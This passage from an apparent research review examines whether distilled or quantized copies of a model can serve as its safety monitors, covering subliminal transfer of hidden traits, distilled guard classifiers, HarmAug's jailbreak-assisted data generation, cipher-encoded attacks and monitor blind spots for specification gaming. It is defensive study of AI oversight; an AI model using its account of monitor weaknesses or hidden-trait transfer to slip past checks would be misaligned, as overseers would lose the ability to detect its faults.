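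Most of that change came from images the teacher got wrong. Agreement on those images rose by about 12 points, compared with about 0.2 for the teacher in the first row. The teacher erred on 36% of test images, so its errors account for about 4.3 points of the 6-point overall rise. Agreement on the images it got right rose by roughly 3 points. In the Nano-GPT experiment, agreement rose by up to 10 points on the teacher's errors and by just over 2 on its correct answers.

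Some of this asymmetry may arise because two competent models already agree on most inputs that one of them gets right, so distillation can add less agreement there. That would weaken the claim that distillation favours errors in particular. It would not affect the recall of a disagreement alarm, which depends only on how often the copy repeats the monitored model's mistakes.

Suppose an operator used such an alarm to monitor the second row's teacher on 1,000 test images. Replacing a network trained on labels with the distilled one would cut the alarms from 196 to 136. Of the 60 lost alarms, about 43 would have caught errors and about 17 would have been false alarms. The teacher makes 361 errors on these images, so the alarm's highest possible recall would fall from 54% to 38%.

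Making the student smaller reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers varied the text student's width from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, at α = 0.9. Over that range, the added agreement on correct answers grew about 2.4 times, while the added agreement on errors grew more than five times. A narrower student therefore copies the teacher less faithfully but also repeats fewer of its mistakes. Students 10% to 20% as wide as the teacher still gained at least as much agreement on errors as on correct answers.

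Accuracy was a poor sign that students had copied their teachers. On SpeechCommands, the best distilled students reached 88.7%, against 87.0% for networks trained on labels alone, but students of the uniform teacher, which had nothing to teach, reached 89.2%. Nano-GPT was an exception, since distillation gave the best accuracy there.

The effect of temperature is less settled. Mason-Williams and colleagues report that raising it sharply reduced transfer, whereas Stanton and colleagues found higher agreement at a temperature of 4 than at 1. The two groups use different losses. Mason-Williams and colleagues' printed formula lacks the factor of τ² that keeps the teacher's signal at full strength, so raising the temperature in their experiments may also have weakened the teacher's influence relative to the true labels.

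### Language models and small training sets

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models with up to 14 billion parameters into students with 0.5 to 7 billion and tested them on 19 tasks. In mathematics, the smallest Qwen student gained 10.4% on average, and the 7-billion-parameter one gained 0.2%.

These results were only weakly linked to fidelity. The correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher was negative in all six mathematics tests, ranging from −0.63 to −0.09, but statistically significant in only two. On eight commonsense tests it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant. Ramesh and colleagues also found that students whose written reasoning was worded more like their teachers' didn't perform better.

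Negative correlations suggest that the more successful students differed more from their teachers. But the students varied in size, and larger ones agreed less with their teachers, so size may account for part of the pattern. The study also lacks a control like Stanton and colleagues' second teacher, so it is hard to tell copying from shared competence. The result on reasoning is more useful for monitors, because a distilled judge may reach the same verdict as its teacher yet give an explanation that doesn't show how the teacher would have reached it.

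In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical students on varying fractions of the teacher's data, one student on the teacher's outputs and the other on the true labels. They found the opposite relation: across datasets and fractions, students that gained more agreement with the teacher from distillation also gained more accuracy, although agreement never reached 100%. With 10% of CIFAR-100, the distilled student scored 60.8% and the label-trained one 35.4%. With all of the data, the scores were 76.5% and 74.4%.

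These findings conflict less than they seem to. A student trained on little data is far less accurate than its teacher, so copying the teacher more closely will usually make it more accurate. Stanton and colleagues' self-distilled student was already at least as accurate as its teacher, so closer copying could not improve it. The correlation in the small-data experiments also doesn't show that closer copying caused the higher accuracy, because a student that improves for any reason will agree more with a mostly correct teacher.

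Researchers disagree more sharply about why distillation helps. The uniform teacher is equivalent to label smoothing, a standard technique that moves a little probability from the correct label to the others. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that the uniform teacher often produced the most accurate students, and they conclude that distillation works largely by discouraging overconfidence. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested label smoothing directly and reject that explanation. On CIFAR-100, smoothing added about 0.4 points to the 10% student, while distillation added 25.

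Differences in the data can explain most of this. Mason-Williams and colleagues generally gave students the same data as the teacher, often after the teacher had nearly memorised it. Lanzillotta and colleagues gave students less data, so the teacher's outputs contained information from examples the students had never seen. They also found that training on the teacher's top answers alone consistently reduced the gain, especially with little data, whereas Lee and colleagues got their best guard model that way. A developer who wants a faithful student should therefore check what the teacher's outputs add to the labels on the chosen inputs, and measure fidelity directly instead of inferring it from accuracy.

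### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also acquire behaviour that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the experiment, which has five steps:

1. The experimenter gives a teacher model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which tells it that it loves cats.
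2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every continuation that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, without the cat prompt, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The experimenter asks this student for its favourite animal and similar questions.

A student often names its teacher's favorite animal far more frequently than the original model does. Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 lists and asked 50 questions 100 times each. In one test, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, while students of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4%. These students learned only from the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

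Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits through computer code and written reasoning, and the traits included misaligned behaviour as well as preferences for particular animals. The effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but inconsistent in open ones. It appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite an exception from Draganov and colleagues (2026), who found that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects.

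### The dispute over the cause

Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + (c / r) · B · A

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and c is a constant that scales the change. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

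In the researchers' tests, the effect rose and then fell as rank increased, with wolves mentioned in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. It disappeared under full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 students had trained with the default prompt of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and removing that prompt cut the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. For some animals, applying the learned change only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect. On this account, a student that can change only in limited ways learns a shortcut that reproduces the teacher's numbers and happens to bring the preference with it.

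Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain what the shortcut consists of. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, shifts its behaviour in one direction. They computed one for the teacher by averaging over many inputs x:

v = average of [activations(trait prompt, x) − activations(neutral prompt, x)]

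They then found that training had shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as v. When they removed v from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to favour the ones that v could make the original model favour (a correlation of 0.75).

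This also suggests why the base model matters. Adding v changes a model's choice of animal and also leaves small traces in unrelated output, such as which digits it tends to write. Another base model represents the same idea with a different vector, so training on those traces doesn't move it towards the same trait. When Blank and colleagues used steering vectors from OLMo to predict number lists written by Qwen, the predictions got worse.

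Between them, the two papers explain when the shortcut appears and how it works. Neither paper found that traits transferred under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues tested this in three models, and found that a weaker and less consistent form of the vector could still pass to the student. In Llama-3.1, Blank and colleagues found an effect, but Nief and colleagues did not.

Results from Hu and colleagues count against treating the effect as only an artifact of LoRA. They show that the lists themselves identify the teacher's prompt. If the original model tries to predict the lists under some other system prompt s, its average loss is:

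loss(s) = constant + KL(outputs under the teacher's prompt ‖ outputs under s)

The true prompt brings the divergence to zero, and in theory no other prompt fits as well. The researchers built a search for well-fitting prompts and ran it 20 times on data from teachers with a strong preference for one of four animals. The search identified the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs.

The search could recover a trait even from data that had no visible effect on the student. Hu and colleagues then trained such students differently, either adding meaningless tokens to the system prompt or training only the table that converts tokens into numbers. Both changes strengthened the effect and produced it in models that had shown none. Like LoRA, the second change restricts training to a small part of the model, though in a different way. The evidence suggests that the trait is present in the data much more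 reliably than it appears in students, and that whether a student acquires it depends on details of training. A developer therefore can't rule out a hidden trait just because one training method failed to transmit it.

### A monitor distilled from the model it watches

Subliminal learning suggests that a monitor distilled from a model with a hidden fault, such as a habit of approving one kind of insecure code, could acquire the fault and so fail to catch it. This could happen even if the developer trained the monitor only on the model's ordinary outputs and filtered out every visible example of the fault.

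How likely a student is to acquire its teacher's faults through subliminal learning depends on how the student is made. In the standard experiment, the student starts with the teacher's original weights and is the same size. A distilled monitor usually has fewer parameters and different starting weights, which should make transfer less likely. However, the transfer set for a general-purpose copy covers many subjects, and Draganov and colleagues found transfer between models under that condition. A quantized copy can acquire a fault without subliminal learning, because it is made from the teacher's finished weights, which already contain the fault. A student classifier is less likely to pick up the monitored model's faults if its teacher is an unrelated guard model, though it can still copy the guard model's mistakes.

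These experiments measured the student's preferences and behaviour, but none used it as a monitor or tested which faults it overlooked in another model's output. A direct test would be to distill one judge from a model with a planted fault and another from the same model without it, then compare how often each judge missed that fault.

A copy built from a different base model may not capture how the monitored model behaves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. They then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that the records left out something about how it would answer. This advantage held only on simple tasks. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*,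 Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested open models without such fine-tuning and found no sign that they predicted themselves better than very similar models could.

Predicting a feature of another model's answer differs from answering the question, so these studies apply only loosely to disagreement alarms. To the extent that they apply, a student with a different base would sometimes disagree with the monitored model only because it had learned that model's habits incompletely. Those disagreements would add false alarms without catching more errors.

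## Experiments on small safety classifiers distilled from large ones

In tests on harmful prompts and replies, several student classifiers have scored close to their teachers on average, and sometimes higher. The gaps between students and teachers are larger on harmless prompts, rare kinds of harm, unfamiliar data and languages other than English.

### More kinds of harmful prompt

Lee and colleagues trained their 435-million-parameter student on WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts and replies, with Llama-Guard-3 as the teacher. They argue that students made this way fall short because the collection has too few kinds of harmful instruction. The student fits those kinds closely and generalises poorly to others. Their remedy, HarmAug, creates more examples in four steps:

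1. A language model with 2 billion parameters writes 100,000 new harmful instructions, guided by examples from the collection. It would normally refuse, so the researchers use a technique that bypasses its safeguards and raises the success rate from 13% to 97%.
2. A second model writes a refusal to each instruction, and a third, which lacks working safeguards, writes a harmful reply.
3. Llama-Guard-3 labels each instruction three times: with the refusal, with the harmful reply and with no reply.
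4. The student trains on the original and synthetic examples together.

A clustering program sorted the original prompts into 65 groups of similar texts and the combined set into 332, so adding the new instructions made the set more varied as well as larger.

The table compares the teacher with a plain student trained only on the original collection and a student trained with HarmAug. OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat contain only prompts, while the other two test sets also contain replies.

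| Test set | Teacher F1 | Plain student F1 | HarmAug student F1 | Teacher AUPRC | Plain student AUPRC | HarmAug student AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.724 | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.482 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.758 | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
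| Average | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.736 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.836 |

The plain student beat its teacher on both averages. Its clearest weakness was on OpenAI Moderation, where its AUPRC was 10 points below the teacher's. HarmAug closed nearly all of that gap and added 7 points on ToxicChat, but changed little on HarmBench and WildGuardMix. This fits the researchers' explanation, since extra variety should help least on a test set from the same source as the training data. Swapping, inserting and deleting words in existing examples helped less, with an average AUPRC of 0.816.

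Among the guards with 7 or 8 billion parameters, WildGuard had the best average F1, at 0.748, and Aegis-Guard had the best average AUPRC, at 0.789. The HarmAug student came second on F1 and first on AUPRC. Running WildGuard on the WildGuardMix test set cost 18 cents, compared with 2.2 cents for the student. According to the paper's text, the student also had the best AUPRC on OpenAI Moderation, but in the paper's table the teacher is slightly ahead.

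The choice of base model mattered more than its size. With the same training data, a 71-million-parameter version of the student's architecture, DeBERTa, had an average AUPRC of 0.759, compared with 0.706 for Qwen2, a general language model with 494 million parameters.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether an automated search could fool the student. They trained a prompt generator to draw replies from a target model that the student would score as harmful, then had the teacher score those replies. The generator's average reward from the student was 0.83, and the teacher's average score was 0.82. When the generator trained against either of two older toxicity classifiers, its reward was 0.84, but the teacher's score was 0.00, meaning those classifiers had flagged text that the teacher rated harmless. The search looked for false alarms, so it doesn't show how easily someone could find harmful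 text that the student misses.

The student and teacher both did poorly on at least one kind of attack, CipherChat, which hides harmful requests by writing them as character codes. Both models' AUPRC on it was below 0.5. The researchers then trained each model further on 25 encoded examples, mixed with ordinary ones. The student's AUPRC rose above 0.9 in half the teacher's training time, while the teacher still did poorly.

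### Guards for ordinary processors

Most guard models need a graphics processor to answer quickly. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained six students that run on a central processing unit (CPU), ranging from a classifier that weighs words and letter sequences to a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled about 97,000 prompts from public datasets in roughly eight hours, marking each as safe or as one of seven categories of harm. Before training the students, the researchers corrected its labels on two kinds of source where they knew it made mistakes.

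They tested all the models on 6,361 English prompts whose labels came from the source benchmarks and not from the teacher. Without this separation, the scores would have measured only agreement with the teacher. The researchers translated the benchmarks' categories into their own seven but did not have people check the result. The test set has four parts:

- 1,585 harmful prompts for development
- 1,176 harmful prompts as the main reference
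- 3,000 adversarial prompts, worded to test whether detection survives hostile phrasing
- 600 harmless prompts, many of which look harmful

The table compares the teacher with the two most useful students, the 0.5-billion-parameter language model and DistilBERT. The language model outputs its verdict as text, while DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter text encoder, outputs a score for each category in one pass. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the seven categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

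| Measure | Teacher, 8 billion | Language model, 0.5 billion | DistilBERT, 66 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, reference prompts | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.500 |
| Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | 0.588 | 0.568 | 0.618 |
| F1 on self-harm, reference prompts | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| F1 on harmful advice, reference prompts | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Harmful prompts flagged, all parts | 73.6% | 70.8% | 77.1% |
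| Harmless prompts flagged | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.3% |
| Median time per request on a CPU | not measured | 128 ms (8-bit version) | 24 ms |

The teacher scored highest on the reference prompts, and DistilBERT scored highest on the adversarial ones. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so the results support the claim that DistilBERT roughly matches the teacher on adversarial text, but not that it does better.

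The difference between false alarm rates of 3.8% and 4.8% is also uncertain, since it reflects 23 versus 29 alarms on the 600 harmless prompts, and those intervals overlap too. The 0.5-billion-parameter student clearly beat Llama Guard 3 1B, a smaller Meta guard that raised false alarms on 11.5% of the harmless prompts.

DistilBERT responded in 24 milliseconds but raised more than twice as many false alarms as the teacher. Among the students, the language model had the lowest false alarm rate, 3.8%, but it was slower. The researchers measured that rate before quantizing the model to 8 bits for the speed test. Quantization lowered its macro-F1 on the reference prompts from 0.503 to 0.467.

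If only 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, about 1.8% of the prompts the language model flagged would be harmful, compared with about 0.7% of those DistilBERT flagged. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms than the test prompts did, because the researchers favoured harmless prompts that resemble violations.

### Rare categories

About 68% of the training prompts were safe, and the rarest category, self-harm, had only about 1,300 examples. A student can get a low training loss on such data by almost never flagging self-harm. To counter this, Cruz Filho and colleagues multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by a weight:

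weight = min(12, √(negative examples / positive examples))

With 1,300 positive examples among 97,000 prompts, the weight is about 8.6, so missing a self-harm prompt adds 8.6 times the usual loss. The square root and the cap keep the rarest category from dominating training.

The researchers tested this by removing the weights from their smallest neural student, which has about 4 million parameters. Its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and the share of harmful prompts it flagged fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. False alarms also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, because the student flagged fewer prompts overall. Adding 22,000 prompts with non-commercial licences, or leaving the teacher's mistakes uncorrected, changed the main scores much less.

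Rebalancing was decisive in this experiment, but the researchers ran it only once, on one small model, with the alarm threshold fixed at 0.5. Lowering the threshold would also catch more harmful prompts, with more false alarms, so it might recover part of the gain from rebalancing. Hinton and colleagues' student, which was trained without any handwritten 3s, similarly improved once they raised its bias term for that digit.

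Rebalancing doesn't help when the problem is how a category is defined. Across the full test set, every model did badly on harmful advice, including the teacher, with an F1 of about 0.20 and recall of about 14%. The models usually labelled such prompts safe or put them in the category for the crime being advised. Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that their definition of harmful advice makes it too hard to separate from similar categories. Training a student to copy the teacher more closely wouldn't help, because the teacher has the same weakness.

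### Data the student has not seen

*Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes ADRAG, a system from Apple researchers meant to help a small classifier handle unfamiliar prompts. For each prompt, ADRAG finds the most similar entries in a database of labelled prompts and passes them to the classifier with the new prompt. These entries can supply missing context. For instance, a request for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed" looks alarming without some sign that this is a song title. Operators can add entries to the database without retraining the model.

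Retrieved examples can also mislead. For a harmless remark about disliking the colour black, the search might retrieve a racist sentence with similar words. The researchers therefore trained the teacher on misleading examples as well as useful ones. They first trained the teacher alone, then both models together, and finally only the student, which learned from the frozen teacher.

The teacher has 395 million parameters and the student 149 million, so the model is compressed much less than in the other studies. The paper's main claim is that the student reaches 98.5% of the performance of WildGuard, an unrelated guard model with 7 billion parameters. That figure matches the average over eight test sets from outside the training data. WildGuard scored higher on every set except JailJudge, and without JailJudge the figure falls to 96.8%.

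The student scored lower than its teacher on all ten test sets. The average gap in F1 was 0.003 on the two sets drawn from the training sources and 0.012 on the eight others. Both gaps were small, but the gap on unfamiliar data was four times as large. On WildJailbreak, an adversarial set, the student scored 0.916 and the teacher 0.932.

In a stricter test, Guo and colleagues trained only on WildJailbreak and evaluated on it and five other datasets. A 395-million-parameter classifier without retrieval averaged 0.557, the teacher 0.600 and the student 0.592. The student kept most of the improvement, though it lost more on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech, where it scored 0.418 against the teacher's 0.451. Neither comparison includes a 149-million-parameter model trained on labels alone, so neither isolates what distillation added.

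The student's speed is a clearer advantage. At 300 requests per second, 90% of its answers took at most 2.83 milliseconds, compared with 46.7 milliseconds for WildGuard. Finding the examples added about 2 milliseconds.

### Other languages

Fedorov and colleagues made Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a safety classifier for phones, using distillation, pruning and 4-bit quantization, and tested it in nine languages. Pruning left it with 12 of its base model's 16 layers. On an Android phone, it starts answering within 2.5 seconds and produces at least 30 tokens per second. The teacher was Llama Guard 2-8B according to the paper's introduction, but Llama Guard 3-8B according to its method section.

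The table gives each model's F1 and false alarm rate on Meta's internal test set. The middle column is for the ordinary 1-billion-parameter guard, which Meta built from the same base model without compressing it.

| Language | Llama Guard 3-8B | Ordinary 1B guard | Compressed student |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939, 4.0% | 0.899, 9.0% | 0.904, 8.4% |
| French | 0.943, 3.6% | 0.939, 1.2% | 0.873, 7.2% |
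| German | 0.877, 3.2% | 0.851, 6.0% | 0.847, 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.873, 3.8% | 0.897, 11.1% | 0.897, 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.875, 2.3% | 0.840, 8.4% | 0.855, 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.860, 6.0% | 0.798, 10.8% | 0.844, 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.871, 5.0% | 0.815, 8.8% | 0.782, 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.890, 3.4% | 0.819, 9.9% | 0.825, 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.915, 4.8% | 0.875, 8.3% | 0.833, 12.1% |

In English, the compressed student slightly outperformed the ordinary 1-billion-parameter guard. The paper claims that the student's F1 was equal or better in five of the eight other languages, but its table shows four: Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The student's false alarm rate was equal or higher in all eight.

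In English, the student raised about twice as many false alarms as the 8-billion-parameter guard. In the other languages, its false alarm rate averaged 10.9%, against 4.0% for the larger model. An operator who set the alarm threshold on English traffic could therefore wrongly block users of other languages much more often. Small size alone doesn't explain the student's higher rate, since Cruz Filho and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter student had a low false alarm rate, though they tested it only in English.

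### Chat models that learned safety from a teacher

Two studies tried to distill safe behaviour itself into chat models. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three open models on those replies, most of which were refusals. They then tested the models on 3,150 other harmful prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were unsafe.

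All three students gave more unsafe answers than before. The last column shows what happened when the researchers trained them only on plain refusals.

| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all replies | After training on plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The Llama increase was not statistically significant. The other two persisted across repeated runs, and Gemma got worse even with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. The increases also varied by language. Qwen's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.7% to 4.4% in widely used languages such as Chinese and Italian, but from 8.0% to 14.1% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

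Zhang and colleagues partly blame what they call boundary replies, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. A language model used as a judge classified about a third of the teacher's replies this way. A student may learn from them to engage with dangerous subjects without learning the judgement that kept the teacher's answers safe. The improvement after removing these replies supports this explanation, although removing them also reduced the amount of training.

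The second study, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), used a richer training signal. Pathmanathan and Huang had teacher reasoning models read a safety policy and write out their reasoning before answering. They then discarded the unsafe examples and trained smaller student models on the rest, without showing them the policy. The teachers had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the students had 0.5 to 14 billion.

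Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students were not reliably safer. Weak teachers could also make students less capable, as when a 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its score on general tests after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The students also kept some unsafe behavior from before distillation. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced mostly safe ones. The unsafe answers were closer than the safe ones to what the student would have written before distillation, in both word probabilities and internal activations. Choosing the answer whose activations were least like those of the undistilled student cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks.

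This transfer was incomplete, but it made students safer. An automated attack that kept revising its prompts succeeded 18% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, compared with 68% against its ordinary instruction-tuned version. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, the rates were 68% and 88%.

These failures don't show that a student classifier would lose its ability to recognise harm. The chat models had to produce safe answers, and further training could erode the safety training they already had. A classifier built on a plain text encoder has no safety training to lose, and it learns from short verdicts, which are easier to imitate than delicate answers. The risk is greater for a copy that judges the output of the model it was made from, because that copy is also a chat model.

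Like the students, classifiers depend on their base model. Lee and colleagues got a weak result with Qwen2 using the same teacher and data, which shows how much the base model can matter. The finding on teacher size is also a reason to test candidate teachers by the students they produce. Cruz Filho and colleagues instead chose their teacher by its own scores, and their hardware couldn't efficiently run guards above 8 billion parameters.

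### Misbehaviour instead of harmful content

A monitor of an AI agent also has to catch misbehaviour in text that may contain nothing offensive, such as code that cheats a test. In January 2026, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, published 3,010 test cases for this. Half contain misbehaviour, and each of those has a harmless counterpart for the same task. The cases cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

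- *Safety and permission violations* include harmful answers and insecure code.
- *Sycophancy and bias* covers wrong answers prompted by a misleading cue. The researchers kept only cases where the same model had answered correctly without the cue.
- *Specification gaming* means exploiting a loophole to appear successful. Two experts had to agree that the model was gaming the task and not simply failing at it.

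One study tested 22 existing language models as monitors. Models that missed less misbehaviour generally raised more false alarms, and open models missed more of it than proprietary ones.

To see whether training could close that gap, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 153,581 examples of misbehaviour and normal behaviour. The labels came from how the researchers built the examples, so this monitor is not a distilled student. Training mostly improved its detection of misbehaviour similar to the training examples, and the gains did not reliably extend to new strategies.

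Lee and colleagues had a milder version of this problem and eased it by generating more kinds of harmful prompts. Generating more kinds of examples is harder for specification gaming, because developers can't easily predict which loopholes a model will find. A stronger teacher would label the known examples more accurately, but it wouldn't supply the missing kinds of example.

### Agreement with the teacher and accuracy against labels

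The main results for all four student classifiers measure accuracy against labels, but researchers often describe these results as evidence of how much of the teacher's knowledge the student kept. A student can score as well as its teacher while making different mistakes. On ToxicChat, Lee and colleagues' student scored 0.628 and its teacher 0.486, which was possible only because the two disagreed on some examples. Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected labels they knew to be wrong, deliberately teaching their students to disagree with the teacher.

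Cruz Filho and colleagues' counts show how little accuracy can reveal about agreement:

| Prompts | Flagged by the teacher | Flagged by DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 5,761 harmful | 4,241 | 4,442 |
| 600 harmless | 29 | 62 |

DistilBERT flagged 201 more harmful prompts and 33 more harmless ones than its teacher. These counts are consistent with the two models agreeing on anywhere from 53.9% to 96.3% of the 6,361 prompts. Agreement would be highest if DistilBERT flagged everything the teacher flagged, leaving only 234 disagreements. It would be lowest if the two missed entirely different harmful prompts and raised false alarms on entirely different harmless ones, for 2,930 disagreements. The true figure is probably nearer the top of the range, because DistilBERT learned from the teacher's labels.

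Neither measure can replace the other. A student that agreed with this teacher on every prompt would still miss 26.4% of the harmful ones.

The overlap between their mistakes also determines whether running both models is worthwhile. An operator who acted whenever either model flagged a prompt would get 77.1% recall on these prompts if DistilBERT caught everything the teacher caught, and 100% if the two never missed the same prompt. Comparing their classifications prompt by prompt would show where the actual recall falls between those limits.

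## Experiments on the safety behaviour of quantized copies

A quantized copy has nearly the same weights as its original but answers some inputs differently. How useful it is as a monitor depends on how often its answers differ and whether the differences are mostly in one direction.

### Changed answers behind stable accuracy

Developers usually test a quantized model by checking that its benchmark accuracy is close to the original's. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed that accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual answers change. They counted a flip whenever an answer went from right to wrong or the reverse. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers defined a similar measure in 2021 for compressed versions of the text encoder BERT.

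The largest Llama model that Dutta and colleagues tested, with 70 billion parameters, scored 63.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Quantizing it to 4 bits with the bitsandbytes library lowered its score by less than one point. But for every 10,000 questions, about 320 answers went from right to wrong and 240 from wrong to right. Another 240 changed from one wrong answer to another. The flip rate doesn't count these changes, but they would also trigger a disagreement alarm.

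The table gives results for this model in four formats. GPTQ and AWQ are methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values.

| Format | Change in accuracy, points | All answers changed | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.55 | 4.6% | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.45 | 5.9% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.76 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
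| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −0.78 | 8.1% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

If an alarm triggered whenever the copy and the original disagreed, the last two columns would also give its false alarm rate and recall. With the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy, the alarm would catch 13.2% of the errors and flag 5.0% of the correct answers.

Wrong answers change more often because the model's top two options are closer in probability. The gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, and Dutta and colleagues found that answers with small gaps changed most. Accuracy stays steady because, although there are fewer wrong answers than right ones, a larger share of the wrong answers change, and enough of them become correct to offset most of the losses.

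Harder tasks produced more flips. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 4-bit copy flipped 18.3% of its answers even though its accuracy rose from 43.3% to 44.2%. On trivia questions, it flipped fewer than 5% of its answers.

The flip rate also closely tracks the KL divergence between the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU. Neither measure shows whether the copy refuses more or less often than the original. The flip rate is the same whether a copy turns 5% of refusals into compliant replies or turns an equal number of compliant replies into refusals.

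### An 8-bit copy as the null

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured direction and volume separately. The study compares three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized copies on the same prompts. In the main test, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, so that the model had only to continue or stop. Refusal is known to be weakest under such a forced start. A language model then judged whether each reply fulfilled the request.

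The first comparison was a control that should show no difference, and rerunning 16-bit models on 100 prompts did reproduce every reply exactly. The 8-bit copies predicted reference text almost as well as their originals but worded most replies differently, and some of those replies received a different label.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit: replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
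| 8-bit: labels changed | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| 8-bit: change in rate of harmful replies, points | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 4-bit: labels changed | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 4-bit: change in rate of harmful replies, points | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the 8-bit copy changed about 54 of the 562 labels. Roughly 29 changed towards harm and 25 away from it, so the overall rate barely changed. Kaya attributes these changes to near ties, where a tiny perturbation changes one early token and the rest of the reply follows from it, so the label can change in either direction. Because a changed label on one prompt is poor evidence of an effect, Kaya reports the net shift in the rate and compares it with the 8-bit shift.

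A disagreement alarm has to act on individual prompts, so flips like these set its noise floor, the rate of alarms it would raise even if the copy were as safe as the original. The floor rises further when models choose their words at random, as deployed chat models usually do. With random word choice, two runs of the same 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B received different labels on 15.1% of the prompts, while a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run differed on 18.1%. For Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 18.9% and 19.4%. Neither increase was statistically significant, so an operator comparing the original with its 4-bit copy would have seen about as many alarms as from running the original twice.

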